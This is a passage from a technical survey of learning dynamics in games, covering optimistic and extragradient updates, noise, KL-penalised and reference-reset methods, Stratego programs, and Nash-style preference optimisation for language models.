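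The optimistic gradient update avoids this problem because it doesn't keep a running total. If a step would raise a probability above 1, the method sets it to 1 and discards the excess. The row player can therefore start moving away from row 1 as soon as another row has a higher payoff. A version that uses the same squared penalty but keeps running totals has the same delay as multiplicative weights. This fits experience with solvers for large sequential games, where variants that discard accumulated regret do much better.

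The theorem covers fixed step sizes. Cai and colleagues conjecture that shrinking steps would not help, because they make the players even slower to change direction. In their simulations with adaptive steps, the cycling continued.

### Playing the average

A 2025 procedure by Cai and colleagues makes the last iterate converge quickly even with this slow method, optimistic multiplicative weights. Each player runs the method privately and plays the average of all the strategies it has produced so far, so the private run's averages become the last iterates of play.

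The private method needs to know how each strategy would have done against the opponent's latest private strategy, which the opponent never plays. Linearity makes it possible to recover this. Let $\bar u^t$ be the list of payoffs that a player's strategies earn against the opponent's average in round $t$. This is the average of the payoffs against the opponent's private strategies in rounds 1 to $t$, so

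$$u^t=t\,\bar u^t-\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}u^k$$

gives the payoffs against the latest one. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors privately chooses rock and then paper. In round 2 it plays each half the time, against which rock, paper and scissors earn −½, ½ and 0. Doubling these numbers and subtracting the first round's payoffs of 0, 1 and −1 leaves −1, 0 and 1, which are the payoffs against paper.

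With $d$ strategies per player, the gap of the last iterate falls in proportion to $\log d/T$. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and 1,000 strategies each, about 2,800 rounds are enough to ensure that neither player can gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy. The guarantee holds after every round. A guarantee for the final round alone would be trivial, because a player could run any method with a convergent average and switch to that average at the end.

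The method requires that every player follow the procedure and that payoffs be linear in each player's mixture. It also requires full feedback: after each round, a player learns what every one of its strategies would have earned. If players learn only the payoff of the strategy they drew, they have to repeat each mixture many times to estimate the other payoffs, and the convergence rate drops to roughly $T^{-1/5}$. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching a gap of 0.01 then takes ten billion rounds.

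This is hard to apply to language models. If a strategy is any string of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the theoretical number of rounds is only about 1.1 million, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies, but each round would require a score for every possible string. To play an average of strategies, a developer would also need to store the checkpoints or train a new model to imitate the mixture.

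### Minibatch noise

Almost all these results assume exact gradients, but developers estimate gradients from a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch. On $xy$, this noise does more damage to extragradient than one might expect. Suppose every gradient has an independent random error with mean zero and mean squared size $\sigma^2$. If $D_k$ is the expected squared distance from equilibrium, then

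$$D_{k+1}=(1-h^2+h^4)\,D_k+h^2(1+h^2)\,\sigma^2.$$

The distance settles where the two effects balance, at $D=\sigma^2(1+h^2)/(1-h^2)$. For small steps this is close to $\sigma^2$, so reducing the step size further barely reduces the distance. The added noise and the inward pull of the look-ahead both shrink in proportion to $h^2$.

Using four times as many examples per minibatch halves the typical distance. In simulations with minibatches of 50 and 200, Daskalakis and colleagues found that the optimistic update stayed stable if the minibatch was reasonably large. Making the trial step longer than the update step also helps. On $xy$, a trial step of 0.5 and an update step of 0.05 reduce the typical distance to $0.26\sigma$.

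Noise in the interaction itself can be worse. Suppose each minibatch gives the payoff $a\,xy$, where $a$ varies between minibatches with mean 1 and variance $s^2$. If the trial and the update use different minibatches, each step multiplies the expected squared distance by

$$1-h^2(1-s^2)+h^4(1+s^2)^2.$$

When $s^2$ is 1 or more, this exceeds 1 for every step size and the players diverge. Using the same minibatch for both gradients restores convergence here for small steps. Chavdarova and colleagues (2019) proved that minibatch noise can make extragradient diverge on games where the exact method converges, and proposed a way to reduce the noise.

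Noise is less of a problem in games where gradient steps themselves pull the players towards equilibrium. The pull is proportional to $h$ and the added noise to $h^2$, so smaller steps reduce the remaining error. The convergence theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues for noisy gradients therefore requires strict coherence, where $\xi(z)\cdot(z-z^*)$ is positive everywhere except at equilibria. The game $xy$ doesn't meet this condition. Ma and colleagues filled in details missing from the proof, but could then show convergence only with high probability, not with certainty.

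### Adversarial process reward models

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the optimistic update to language models. The critic is a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Labelled examples of subtly wrong steps are expensive, so a generator learns to produce them. It rewrites a correct step from a worked mathematics problem, and the critic judges whether the rewritten step is correct. The true label comes from a fixed set of rules for comparing the rewritten step with the original.

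The critic earns 1 for a right decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. The generator earns 1 for a faulty step that the critic accepts, gets 0 if the critic catches it, and loses 1 if the step is still correct. In one die-rolling problem, the generator at first just miscounted the odd faces. Later in training, it calculated two probabilities correctly but took a plain average where the problem required a weighted one.

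The game is general-sum, and each player's objective includes a penalty for moving away from its initial policy and a bonus for keeping its outputs varied. The paper claims that with these terms the optimistic update converges exponentially fast to a unique Nash equilibrium. It argues that the terms make each player's objective curve downwards in its own policy, and that this makes the joint gradient strongly monotone. In the earlier notation for pull and rotation, strong monotonicity means that all eigenvalues of the symmetric part $S$ stay above some positive number.

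That inference is valid in zero-sum games, where the players' influences on each other cancel out of $S$, but it can fail in general-sum games. For example, if one player chooses $x$ to minimise $\tfrac12\tau x^2-axy$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise $\tfrac12\tau y^2-axy$, each loss curves upwards in that player's own variable. But when $a > \tau$, players who start on the same side of zero keep driving each other further from it.

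The condition also fails for the paper's own rewards, at least in a simplified version of the game. Suppose the generator chooses between one faulty and one correct version of a step, and the critic sets a probability of accepting each. With the paper's penalty and bonus weights, both 0.01, and all probabilities at one half, the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is about −1.04. The players could still converge, because this small game passes the local eigenvalue test at any equilibrium, but the proof doesn't establish that they do.

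Juneja and colleagues also ran a different optimiser from the one they analysed. Their theorem applies to two players who update simultaneously with exact gradients. In the experiments, they combined optimistic updates with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the model's outputs, and estimated the gradients from batches of four. They trained one model for five training steps while the other stayed frozen, then switched. Half of the critic's training examples were correct steps and half were faulty ones from current and past generators. The theorem also concerns probabilities over outputs, while training changes network weights, and they say in a footnote that they do not claim to be able to find the equilibrium.

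When players train in blocks on $xy$, each player's gradient stays constant while its opponent is frozen, so the optimistic correction affects only the first step of each block. If each player stores its gradient from the end of its previous block, steps of 0.1 in blocks of five still halve the distance from equilibrium in about 13 rounds. There is no comparable guarantee with noisy gradients from batches of four.

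Juneja and colleagues used the trained critic to guide four other language models through five mathematics benchmarks, sampling up to five candidates for each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier process reward model, though the unweighted mean of their published scores gives a gain of about 2.3. The adversarial training took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for the earlier method.

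They also removed the optimistic update and the variety bonus, separately and together, and measured one solver's overall accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 85.2% |
| Without the variety bonus | 80.9% |
| Without the optimistic update | 79.2% |
| Without either | 78.4% |

The optimistic update adds 6 points when the bonus is present and 2.5 when it is absent. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that look-ahead helps a language-model critic, but benchmark accuracy doesn't show why. The update could have damped a cycle between the generator and the critic, or it could have worked better at the chosen learning rate. A cross-play table between saved generators and critics would help distinguish these explanations. Juneja and colleagues write that "further work is needed to understand large-scale training dynamics", and call for algorithms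 that make such training more stable.

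## Damping with penalties and reference policies

Look-ahead methods change how the players compute their steps. Another approach keeps the plain simultaneous step and instead changes the game by penalizing each player for its distance from a reference point. The penalty provides the inward pull that the game $xy$ lacks.

### A penalty on both players

Suppose each player of $xy$ pays $k/2$ times its squared distance from zero. The payoff becomes $\tfrac k2x^2+xy-\tfrac k2y^2$, and the simultaneous steps are

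$$x_{n+1}=(1-hk)x_n-h\,y_n,\qquad y_{n+1}=(1-hk)y_n+h\,x_n.$$

Squaring and adding cancels the cross terms, so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

$$(1-hk)^2+h^2=1-2hk+h^2(1+k^2).$$

This is below 1 exactly when

$$h<\frac{2k}{1+k^2}.$$

For $k=0.1$, this is the limit of about 0.2 that the eigenvalue test gave earlier. The distance shrinks fastest at half the limit, $h=k/(1+k^2)$, where each step divides it by $\sqrt{1+k^2}$. For $k=0.1$, halving the distance then takes about 139 steps.

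### Penalties on a GAN's critic

In the Dirac-GAN, the critic's slope $\psi$ and the generator's output $\theta$ circle the equilibrium because nothing flattens the slope. Mescheder and colleagues add a penalty of $\tfrac\gamma2\psi^2$ to the critic's loss. With the usual loss function, the eigenvalues become

$$-\frac\gamma2\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}4-\frac14},$$

so any positive $\gamma$ makes the pair converge for small enough steps. The generator pays nothing but settles anyway, much as a pull on the judge alone settled all three models in the three-learner toy. At $\gamma=1$ the rotation disappears. A much stronger penalty slows convergence, because the critic then hardly responds to the generator. The slowest decay rate falls from 0.5 at $\gamma=1$ to 0.025 at $\gamma=10$.

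For larger GANs, they penalise the squared slope of the critic's score, averaged over either the real or the generated data. They prove that training converges if it starts close enough to the solution, even when the data fill only a thin slice of the space, as long as the generator can reproduce the data and the critic can detect any departure from them. On ImageNet photographs from 1,000 categories and on large images of celebrity faces, training without a penalty soon produced only a few kinds of image, while training with the penalty on real data was stable.

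These penalties pull the critic's slope on the data towards zero. This doesn't move the equilibrium, because a critic facing a perfect generator should have zero slope there already. Another common penalty, WGAN-GP, pulls the slope towards a nonzero value, and the Dirac-GAN does not converge under it.

Consensus optimisation doesn't require knowing the equilibrium in advance. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) penalise both players by $\gamma$ times $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$, half the squared norm of their joint gradient. For the game $xy$, this equals $\tfrac\gamma2(x^2+y^2)$, the quadratic penalty above. They prove that, with small steps, the method converges locally to local Nash equilibria of zero-sum games. On data with eight clusters, a GAN under plain simultaneous training kept jumping between clusters for 20,000 steps, while consensus optimisation converged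 smoothly.

A large $\gamma$ can, however, make training converge to the wrong point. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $-\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12y^2$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. The origin is the worst choice for both, and plain training moves away from it. With $\gamma$ above 1, consensus optimisation holds them there, because its penalty favours any point with small gradients. The method also needs second derivatives, and estimating $\|\xi\|^2$ from a minibatch adds a bias inversely proportional to the batch size. The second derivatives and the bias would both be serious problems for a language model that learns from noisy verdicts on sampled text.

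### The penalty moves the solution

In most games nobody knows where the equilibrium is, so the reference point will be somewhere else. If the players pay for their distance from $r_x$ and $r_y$ instead of from zero, training stops where

$$y+k(x-r_x)=0,\qquad x-k(y-r_y)=0,$$

which gives

$$x=\frac{k^2r_x-k\,r_y}{1+k^2},\qquad y=\frac{k\,r_x+k^2r_y}{1+k^2}.$$

With both references at 1 and $k=0.1$, the players converge to about $(-0.089,\,0.109)$ instead of the true equilibrium, $(0,0)$. In general, this solution's distance from the true equilibrium is $k/\sqrt{1+k^2}$ times the reference point's distance from it.

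| Strength $k$ | Largest stable step | Steps to halve the distance, at the best step size | Remaining error, as a share of the reference's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 13,864 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 139 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.198 | under 1 | 99.5% |

The third column refers to the distance from the penalised solution. With a strong penalty, the players reach that solution almost at once, but it is barely better than the reference. With a weak penalty, the solution is accurate, but reducing its error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many steps, because the damping and the usable step size both shrink in proportion to $k$.

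### Resetting the reference

The remedy is to solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference, and repeat. With $k=0.1$, each round reduces the distance to the true equilibrium to about a tenth of its previous value. If the first reference is $(1,1)$, at a distance of 1.41, the first three solutions are at distances of 0.14, 0.014 and 0.0014.

Repeatedly resetting the reference to the solution of each game is equivalent to the proximal point method from the previous section. At the solution $z$ of a game with reference $r$, the gradients satisfy $\xi(z)+k(z-r)=0$, so $z=r-\xi(z)/k$, which is a proximal point step of size $1/k$. Like each proximal point step, each reset requires its own training run. A weaker penalty requires fewer resets, but each run takes longer.

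For $xy$, we can calculate how accurately a developer must solve each inner problem. The table uses $k=h=0.1$ and starts both the players and the reference at distance 1.

| Reference reset every | Distance from equilibrium after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 145 |
| 10 steps | 24 |
| 50 steps | 0.0005 |
| 100 steps | 0.003 |
| 500 steps | 0.018 |
| never | 0.10 |

If the reference policy is updated to match the players' current policies at every step, the penalty has no effect and the players spiral outward. Updating it every ten steps is also too frequent. The best interval in the table is 50 steps, which ends long before the inner problem is solved. That result is partly luck, because a full cycle takes about 62 steps and the players happen to be in a good position when the reference is reset. Longer intervals are safer but waste steps.

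### Penalties on policies

For a model that assigns probabilities to outputs, the usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call the reference a magnet and their method magnetic mirror descent. If $q(a)$ is the expected payoff of output $a$ against the opponent's current policy, the new policy maximises

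$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1h\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_n),$$

where $\rho$ is the magnet and $\pi_n$ the current policy.

Only the first KL term damps the game. The second keeps each update small, so it acts as a step size, and smaller steps alone only slow the spiral. PPO's limit on each update has the same effect, so it doesn't damp the game either.

For a finite list of outputs, the update has a closed form:

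$$\pi_{n+1}(a)\;\propto\;\left[\pi_n(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha h}\,e^{h\,q(a)}\right]^{\frac1{1+\alpha h}}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this update is multiplicative weights, which spirals outward. A positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent smaller than 1, so the influence of old payoffs shrinks by a factor of $1+\alpha h$ per step. This prevents the ever-growing running totals that made multiplicative weights slow to change direction.

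Sokota and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum matrix games, the players' divergence from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\alpha h$ at every step if $h\le\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. They extend the result to sequential games, such as poker, by representing strategies differently. If the magnet is uniform, the penalised equilibrium is called a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but never exclusively.

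The version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win with rock counts double shows the drawback. With a uniform magnet and $\alpha=0.2$, the players converge to about 29% rock, 49% paper and 22% scissors, instead of 25%, 50% and 25%. Each could then gain 0.065 by switching to paper, so the duality gap is 0.13. The theorem allows a step size of 0.05, which guarantees that the divergence halves within 70 steps. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.02 makes the gap about ten times smaller, but the guaranteed halving time rises to about 6,900 steps.

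A developer can approach the true equilibrium by gradually weakening the penalty or by moving the magnet. Sokota and colleagues tested both methods on small games but did not prove that either converges. Both performed about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard solver whose convergence guarantee covers only the average iterate. An improved version of that solver outperformed both methods.

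Researchers also tested magnetic mirror descent by training neural networks on two board games in which the players can't see each other's moves. To estimate how exploitable each network was, they froze it and trained an opponent against it for ten million steps. The networks trained with magnetic mirror descent became harder to exploit as their training went from one million to ten million steps, while those trained with ordinary PPO did not reliably improve.

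### Regularised dynamics and Stratego

Perolat, Munos and colleagues at DeepMind had already analysed moving references for sequential games in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020). They subtract $\alpha\log(\pi(a)/\rho(a))$ from a player's reward for choosing $a$, and add the same amount to the opponent's. On average, each player's reward falls by its own KL penalty and rises by the opponent's, so the game stays zero-sum.

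In continuous time, play converges exponentially fast to the equilibrium of the modified game. If each solution becomes the next reference, each round reduces the divergence from a true equilibrium by at least the divergence between the new and old references. The sequence provably converges to a Nash equilibrium when every equilibrium uses all the strategies, and this condition is conjectured to be unnecessary.

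Both ways of removing the bias were tested on Leduc poker, a small test game. Lowering the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.05 during training gave a duality gap of 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 of an earlier neural method, but training could diverge if the final weight was too low. Resetting the reference policy every 75,000 steps was less sensitive to the choice of weight and worked even with very large weights.

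Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used resets to train DeepNash. Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, so good players must bluff and vary their play. The paper illustrates the method on matching pennies, with a penalty weight of 0.2 and both references at 99.9% heads. After the first round, one player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Continuing the calculation gives about 47% and 39% after the second round, and 48% and 50% after the third. Near equilibrium, each reset shrinks the players' log-odds to 0.196 of their previous size, the same factor that the formula for $xy$ gives with $k=0.2$.

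On Stratego, DeepNash kept the same weight and changed the reference every 10,000 learning steps at first and every 100,000 later. It used about 160 references over 7.2 million steps. Each step used a batch of 768 games, so each later inner problem used about 77 million games' worth of data. To avoid an abrupt change at each reset, training blended the old reference into the new one over the first half of each interval.

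DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego matches on the online platform Gravon in April 2022 and placed third among its ranked players. The network gave every legal move some probability, so an opponent could wait for a rare blunder. To prevent this, the developers added a stage that removed moves with a probability below 3%. They describe the result as an approximate equilibrium, but the evidence is its match record, because measuring the duality gap would require computing a best response, which is intractable in Stratego.

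*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a later program that surpassed DeepNash at far lower cost. Ataraxos builds on magnetic mirror descent, starting with a strong penalty and large updates and reducing both together. The step size has to shrink with the penalty because stability requires $h<2k/(1+k^2)$, which limits the step to about $2k$ when the penalty is weak. If a developer weakens the penalty but keeps the step size, the spiral eventually returns.

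Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, after training that cost a few thousand dollars. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in an opponent that didn't adapt to him, so the series was a rough test of exploitability as well as strength. The comparison with DeepNash doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty schedule, because Ataraxos also searches ahead during play and trained on a very fast simulator. The same approach produced the best program for a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, although the guarantees above don't cover teams.

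Strong play doesn't prove that a run has converged. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used what they call plain policy-gradient self-play to train a network on a strategy game with hidden information. The network beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, but a running average of its weights consistently played better than the latest weights. Averaging weights doesn't necessarily average behaviour, but it may work well when the checkpoints are close together. DeepNash similarly used a running average of recent weights for each new reference policy.

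### Noisy gradients

Penalties cope with minibatch noise better than look-ahead does. If each gradient on $xy$ has an independent error with mean squared size $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance from the penalised solution settles at

$$\frac{h\,\sigma^2}{2k-h(1+k^2)}.$$

With $k=0.1$, the typical distance is $0.23\sigma$ for steps of 0.01 and $0.07\sigma$ for steps of 0.001. With extragradient, the distance stays near $\sigma$ however small the steps are.

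Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, use this to prove a guarantee for the last iterate. They keep the penalty strength $k$ fixed and reset the reference, which they call the slingshot strategy, at regular intervals. Their theorems cover monotone games, in which the symmetric part $S$ has no negative eigenvalue anywhere. These include convex-concave games and networks of two-player zero-sum games.

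A standard bound on the players' possible gains falls in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the length of the run, if the gradients are exact, the steps are below $2k/(3k^2+8L^2)$, and the intervals grow with $\log T$. Here $L$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. For $xy$ with $k=0.1$, the theorem covers steps of up to 0.025, an eighth of the true limit.

With noisy gradients, the inner problems take much longer to solve. The intervals between resets grow like $T^{4/5}$, so only about $T^{1/5}$ resets fit into $T$ steps, and the guaranteed rate drops to $\log T/T^{1/10}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, bringing the bound down to 0.01 would take $10^{20}$ steps. Real games can be much easier than this worst case. In simulations of three-player games with noisy payoffs, Abe and colleagues' method still converged quickly, while multiplicative weights and its optimistic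 version did worse.

### Using a reference policy in joint training

Developers of language models often already penalise divergence from a reference policy, mainly to keep the text fluent and limit exploitation of the reward model. This penalty also damps rotation, but a weight chosen for fluency may be far too small for that. Juneja and colleagues used weights of 0.01, with rewards between −1 and 1. A large weight, however, keeps the generator close to its old answers if the reference is the model from before joint training. Magnetic Preference Optimization and COMAL address this problem by moving the reference during training.

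Resetting the reference can fail in games that aren't monotone. In Letcher's counterexample, the players circle in a ring around the origin. A penalty of strength 2 on both players for their distance from the origin makes the game stable, but they come to rest at a point where, in the original game, either could gain by moving. If the reference starts slightly off the origin instead, the first solution is about 1.4 times as far from the origin as the reference, and each reset pushes the next solution further out until the players are back in the ring.

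A reset can therefore test whether a run that looks stable has settled. In the quadratic case, the distance the models move after a reset, multiplied by $k$, equals the size of the original game's gradient at the new solution. If the models start moving again, the penalty was holding them in place. If they barely move, the gradient is small, although it could also be small at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

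## Last-iterate methods for language models in preference games

DeepNash and Ataraxos learned a board game, where the rules decide who wins. Most writing tasks have no such rules, so developers train a judge model on human comparisons and use it to pick the winner between two competing policies. Several methods are claimed to make the last iterate, and not just the average, reach an equilibrium.

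### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, formulated the preference game, in which two policies answer the same prompt and each one's payoff is its win rate under a preference model. The model gives the probability $P(y\succ y')$ that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The two win rates add up to 1, so the game is in effect zero-sum. It is also symmetric, so some policy is an equilibrium strategy for both sides, and that policy wins at least half the time against any rival. The symmetry also lets a developer train a single network against itself.

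Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. People prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. A policy that always gives A loses 70% of the time to one that always gives C, and policies that always give B or always give C can be beaten in the same way. The only equilibrium is the uniform policy, which gives each answer a third of the time. Any answer wins 50% of the time on average against this policy, because it ties with itself, beats one alternative 70% of the time, and beats the other 30% of the time.

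In a symmetric game like this, the duality gap is twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds one half. It is 0.4 for a policy that always gives the same answer.

A reward model can't represent such a cycle, since it gives each answer a single score. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle, in which each answer beats the next by about two to one. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, at 32.3% of the population, the reward model scores one answer slightly above the others, and a generator that maximises the score gives only that answer, which loses to one of the alternatives about 66% of the time. If that group is slightly larger than the others, the generator switches entirely to a different answer. The equilibrium policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases.

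Cycles like this can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent, because different people can make up the majority for each pair of answers. No other model can beat a model at the equilibrium under the judge's preferences, but the equilibrium model's answers may still be false.

### One update with different opponents

Most of the algorithms are versions of one update:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\;\pi_{\rm ref}(y)^{\eta\tau}\;e^{\eta P(y\succ\omega_t)}.$$

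Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\tau$ is the weight of the KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and $\omega_t$ is the opponent. Answers that beat the opponent become more likely. The methods differ in which opponent they use, whether they include the penalty, and whether they update the reference policy.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use the current policy as the opponent and set $\tau$ to zero, so their method, SPPO, is multiplicative weights. They prove that the duality gap of the average iterate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. The last iterate, however, spirals outward. In the 70% game with $\eta=1$, a policy that starts near the equilibrium takes about 55 rounds to circle it once and ends 44% further away.

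Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, keeps a fixed reference policy and trains the current policy against a blend of the two. Its last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game rather than the original one, with an error proportional to $1/T$. Suppose the reference in the 70% game gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With $\tau=0.1$, the penalised equilibrium is 58% A, 8% B and 34% C, and a rival that always gives C wins 60% of the time. With $\tau=0.01$, the best rival wins 50.8% of the time.

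The blend is also hard to sample from, because it multiplies the probabilities of whole answers, and normalising the result would require summing over every possible answer. Munos and colleagues instead use an approximation, which their theorem doesn't cover.

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO), by Wang and colleagues, and COMAL, by Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), aim for the equilibrium of the original game. Both repeatedly solve a penalised game and use the solution as the next reference. Liu and colleagues prove that the divergence from an equilibrium never increases from one reference to the next, and that the references converge to an equilibrium. The table shows the results of this scheme on the 70% game with $\tau=0.1$, with each penalised game solved exactly.

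| Resets | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate | Divergence from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 64.0% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 58.3% | 7.6% | 34.1% | 60.1% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 30.5% | 14.6% | 54.9% | 54.9% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 20.9% | 28.4% | 50.7% | 56.0% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 22.7% | 39.7% | 37.6% | 53.0% | 0.03 |

The divergence falls by about half at most resets, but the policy still circles the equilibrium as it approaches. At the third reset, the policy becomes easier to beat even though it is closer to equilibrium. A developer who measured only the best rival's win rate could mistake this for a failure.

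For each of these training runs, Liu and colleagues' theorem allows step sizes of up to 0.196 and guarantees that the divergence from the penalised equilibrium halves within about 70 steps.

The remaining methods use a look-ahead step. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) use the extragradient method, which takes a trial step and then updates the original policy using the trial policy as the opponent. The last iterate converges to the penalised equilibrium, with the error multiplied by about $1-\eta\tau$ each round, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the penalty strength. They also claim that it gets within $\varepsilon$ of an equilibrium of the original game in roughly $1/\varepsilon$ rounds. Noise in the estimated win rates adds a term proportional to $1/\tau^2$ to the error bound. At a fixed step size, weakening the penalty tenfold to get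 closer to the original equilibrium makes this term a hundred times larger.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, drop the penalty and use an optimistic update, which they call ONPO:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,[\,2P(y\succ\pi_t)-P(y\succ\pi_{t-1})\,]}.$$

ONPO is optimistic multiplicative weights applied to a policy that plays against itself. Its average iterate has a duality gap proportional to $1/T$, and if the equilibrium is unique, the last iterate converges geometrically. In the 70% game with $\eta=1$, 100 rounds of ONPO near the equilibrium halve the distance from it, while 100 rounds of SPPO almost double that distance.

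| Method | Opponent | Reference | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | current policy | none | average iterate, original game, gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ | exact updates |
| Nash-MD | blend of current policy and reference | fixed | last iterate, penalised game, error of order $1/T$ | exact sampling from the blend |
| MPO | current policy | replaced at intervals | last iterate, original game, no rate | small steps, intervals long enough |
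| COMAL | current policy | replaced at each solution | last iterate, original game, no rate | an equilibrium that uses every available answer |
| EGPO | policy after a trial step | fixed | last iterate, penalised game, geometric rate; original game within $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds | exact win rates, otherwise a residual error |
| ONPO | current policy, corrected for its latest change | none | average iterate, original game, gap of order $1/T$; last iterate, geometric rate | small steps; a unique equilibrium for the last iterate |

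*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a method called Nash Prox. The paper defines the penalised game with an arbitrary reference policy, so the reference can change at every step, as the proximal point method requires. It measures a policy's suboptimality by the most a rival could gain against it, counting both players' penalties. Without penalties, this measure equals half the duality gap, and it is 0.2 for a policy that always gives A in the 70% game.

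### How the assumptions fare on real text

COMAL's theorem assumes an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every answer the starting model can produce. Any answer used in an equilibrium must win exactly half the time against that equilibrium. A language model gives some probability to almost any string, including gibberish, so no such equilibrium exists if the judge reliably rejects gibberish. Perolat and colleagues' proof for resets relies on the same assumption.

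ONPO's assumption of a unique equilibrium is also doubtful. If the judge treats two paraphrases identically and an equilibrium uses one of them, shifting probability from that one to the other gives a second equilibrium. Wang and colleagues state that equilibria of two-player constant-sum games are unique, which is wrong for the same reason, but their convergence lemma allows for several equilibria.

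A geometric rate does not guarantee fast convergence. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the error shrinks like $C^{-t}$ for some constant $C$ above 1, but $C$ could be very close to 1. Cai and colleagues' two-by-two example showed that optimistic multiplicative weights can take arbitrarily long to converge. That example isn't a symmetric preference game, but ONPO uses the same kind of update and has the same long memory of past payoffs.

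For answers of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, starting from a uniform policy, Zhang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the average policy's duality gap falls to 0.1 after about 2,100 rounds, which means no rival beats it more than 55% of the time. Their corresponding bound for plain multiplicative weights is about 4.4 million rounds. They note that practitioners typically run about three rounds, so storing every checkpoint and drawing one at random would be feasible. That weakens the usual case against average-iterate methods, but neither bound is useful after only three rounds.

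The experiments also use much larger steps than the theorems allow. ONPO's last-iterate theorem requires $\eta$ to be at most 1/8, but the published runs use values from about 67 to 200. Liu and colleagues start with $\eta=500$ and $\eta\tau=1/3$, so $\tau$ is about 0.0007. At that $\tau$, their theorem limits the step size to about 0.0013. Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000. An exact update of this size in the 70% game would usually put nearly all the probability on one answer.

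Real training probably moves the model much less than these nominal step sizes suggest. With $\eta=1{,}000$, the update should raise an answer's log-probability by 500 if the answer always wins, and a limited number of gradient steps is unlikely to achieve that. This gap makes it hard to tell whether a run comes close to meeting the conditions of its theorem.

MPO's implementation departs from its theory in another way. In the proof, both players respond to each other's current policies. To save memory, the implementation keeps one extra model, which serves as both the opponent and the reference, and replaces it with the current policy at intervals. If $\rho$ is this frozen model, every exact update within an interval leads to a policy of the form

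$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\rho(y)\,e^{c\,P(y\succ\rho)},\qquad 0<c<1/\tau.$$

When the interval ends, the new policy becomes $\rho$ and the process repeats. This is multiplicative weights with step size $c$, which would spiral outward in the 70% game however long the intervals are. Resetting the reference can't damp the rotation because the opponent stays fixed within each interval. COMAL avoids this by generating new answers from the current policy at each inner step, while keeping an older policy as the reference.

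### Estimating a win rate from samples

The updates require $P(y\succ\omega_t)$, an answer's average win rate against the opponent's answers. SPPO estimates it by sampling five answers per prompt and comparing them all with each other. It then trains the model to change each answer's log-probability by $\eta$ times the difference between its estimated win rate and one half. The one half approximates the exact normalising term, which would take more samples to estimate.

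Zhang and colleagues object that estimating one win rate to within 0.1 would take more than 100 comparisons. Noisy estimates seem to matter less than this suggests, since SPPO's final score on a chatbot benchmark was 28.3% with two answers per estimate and 28.5% with five.

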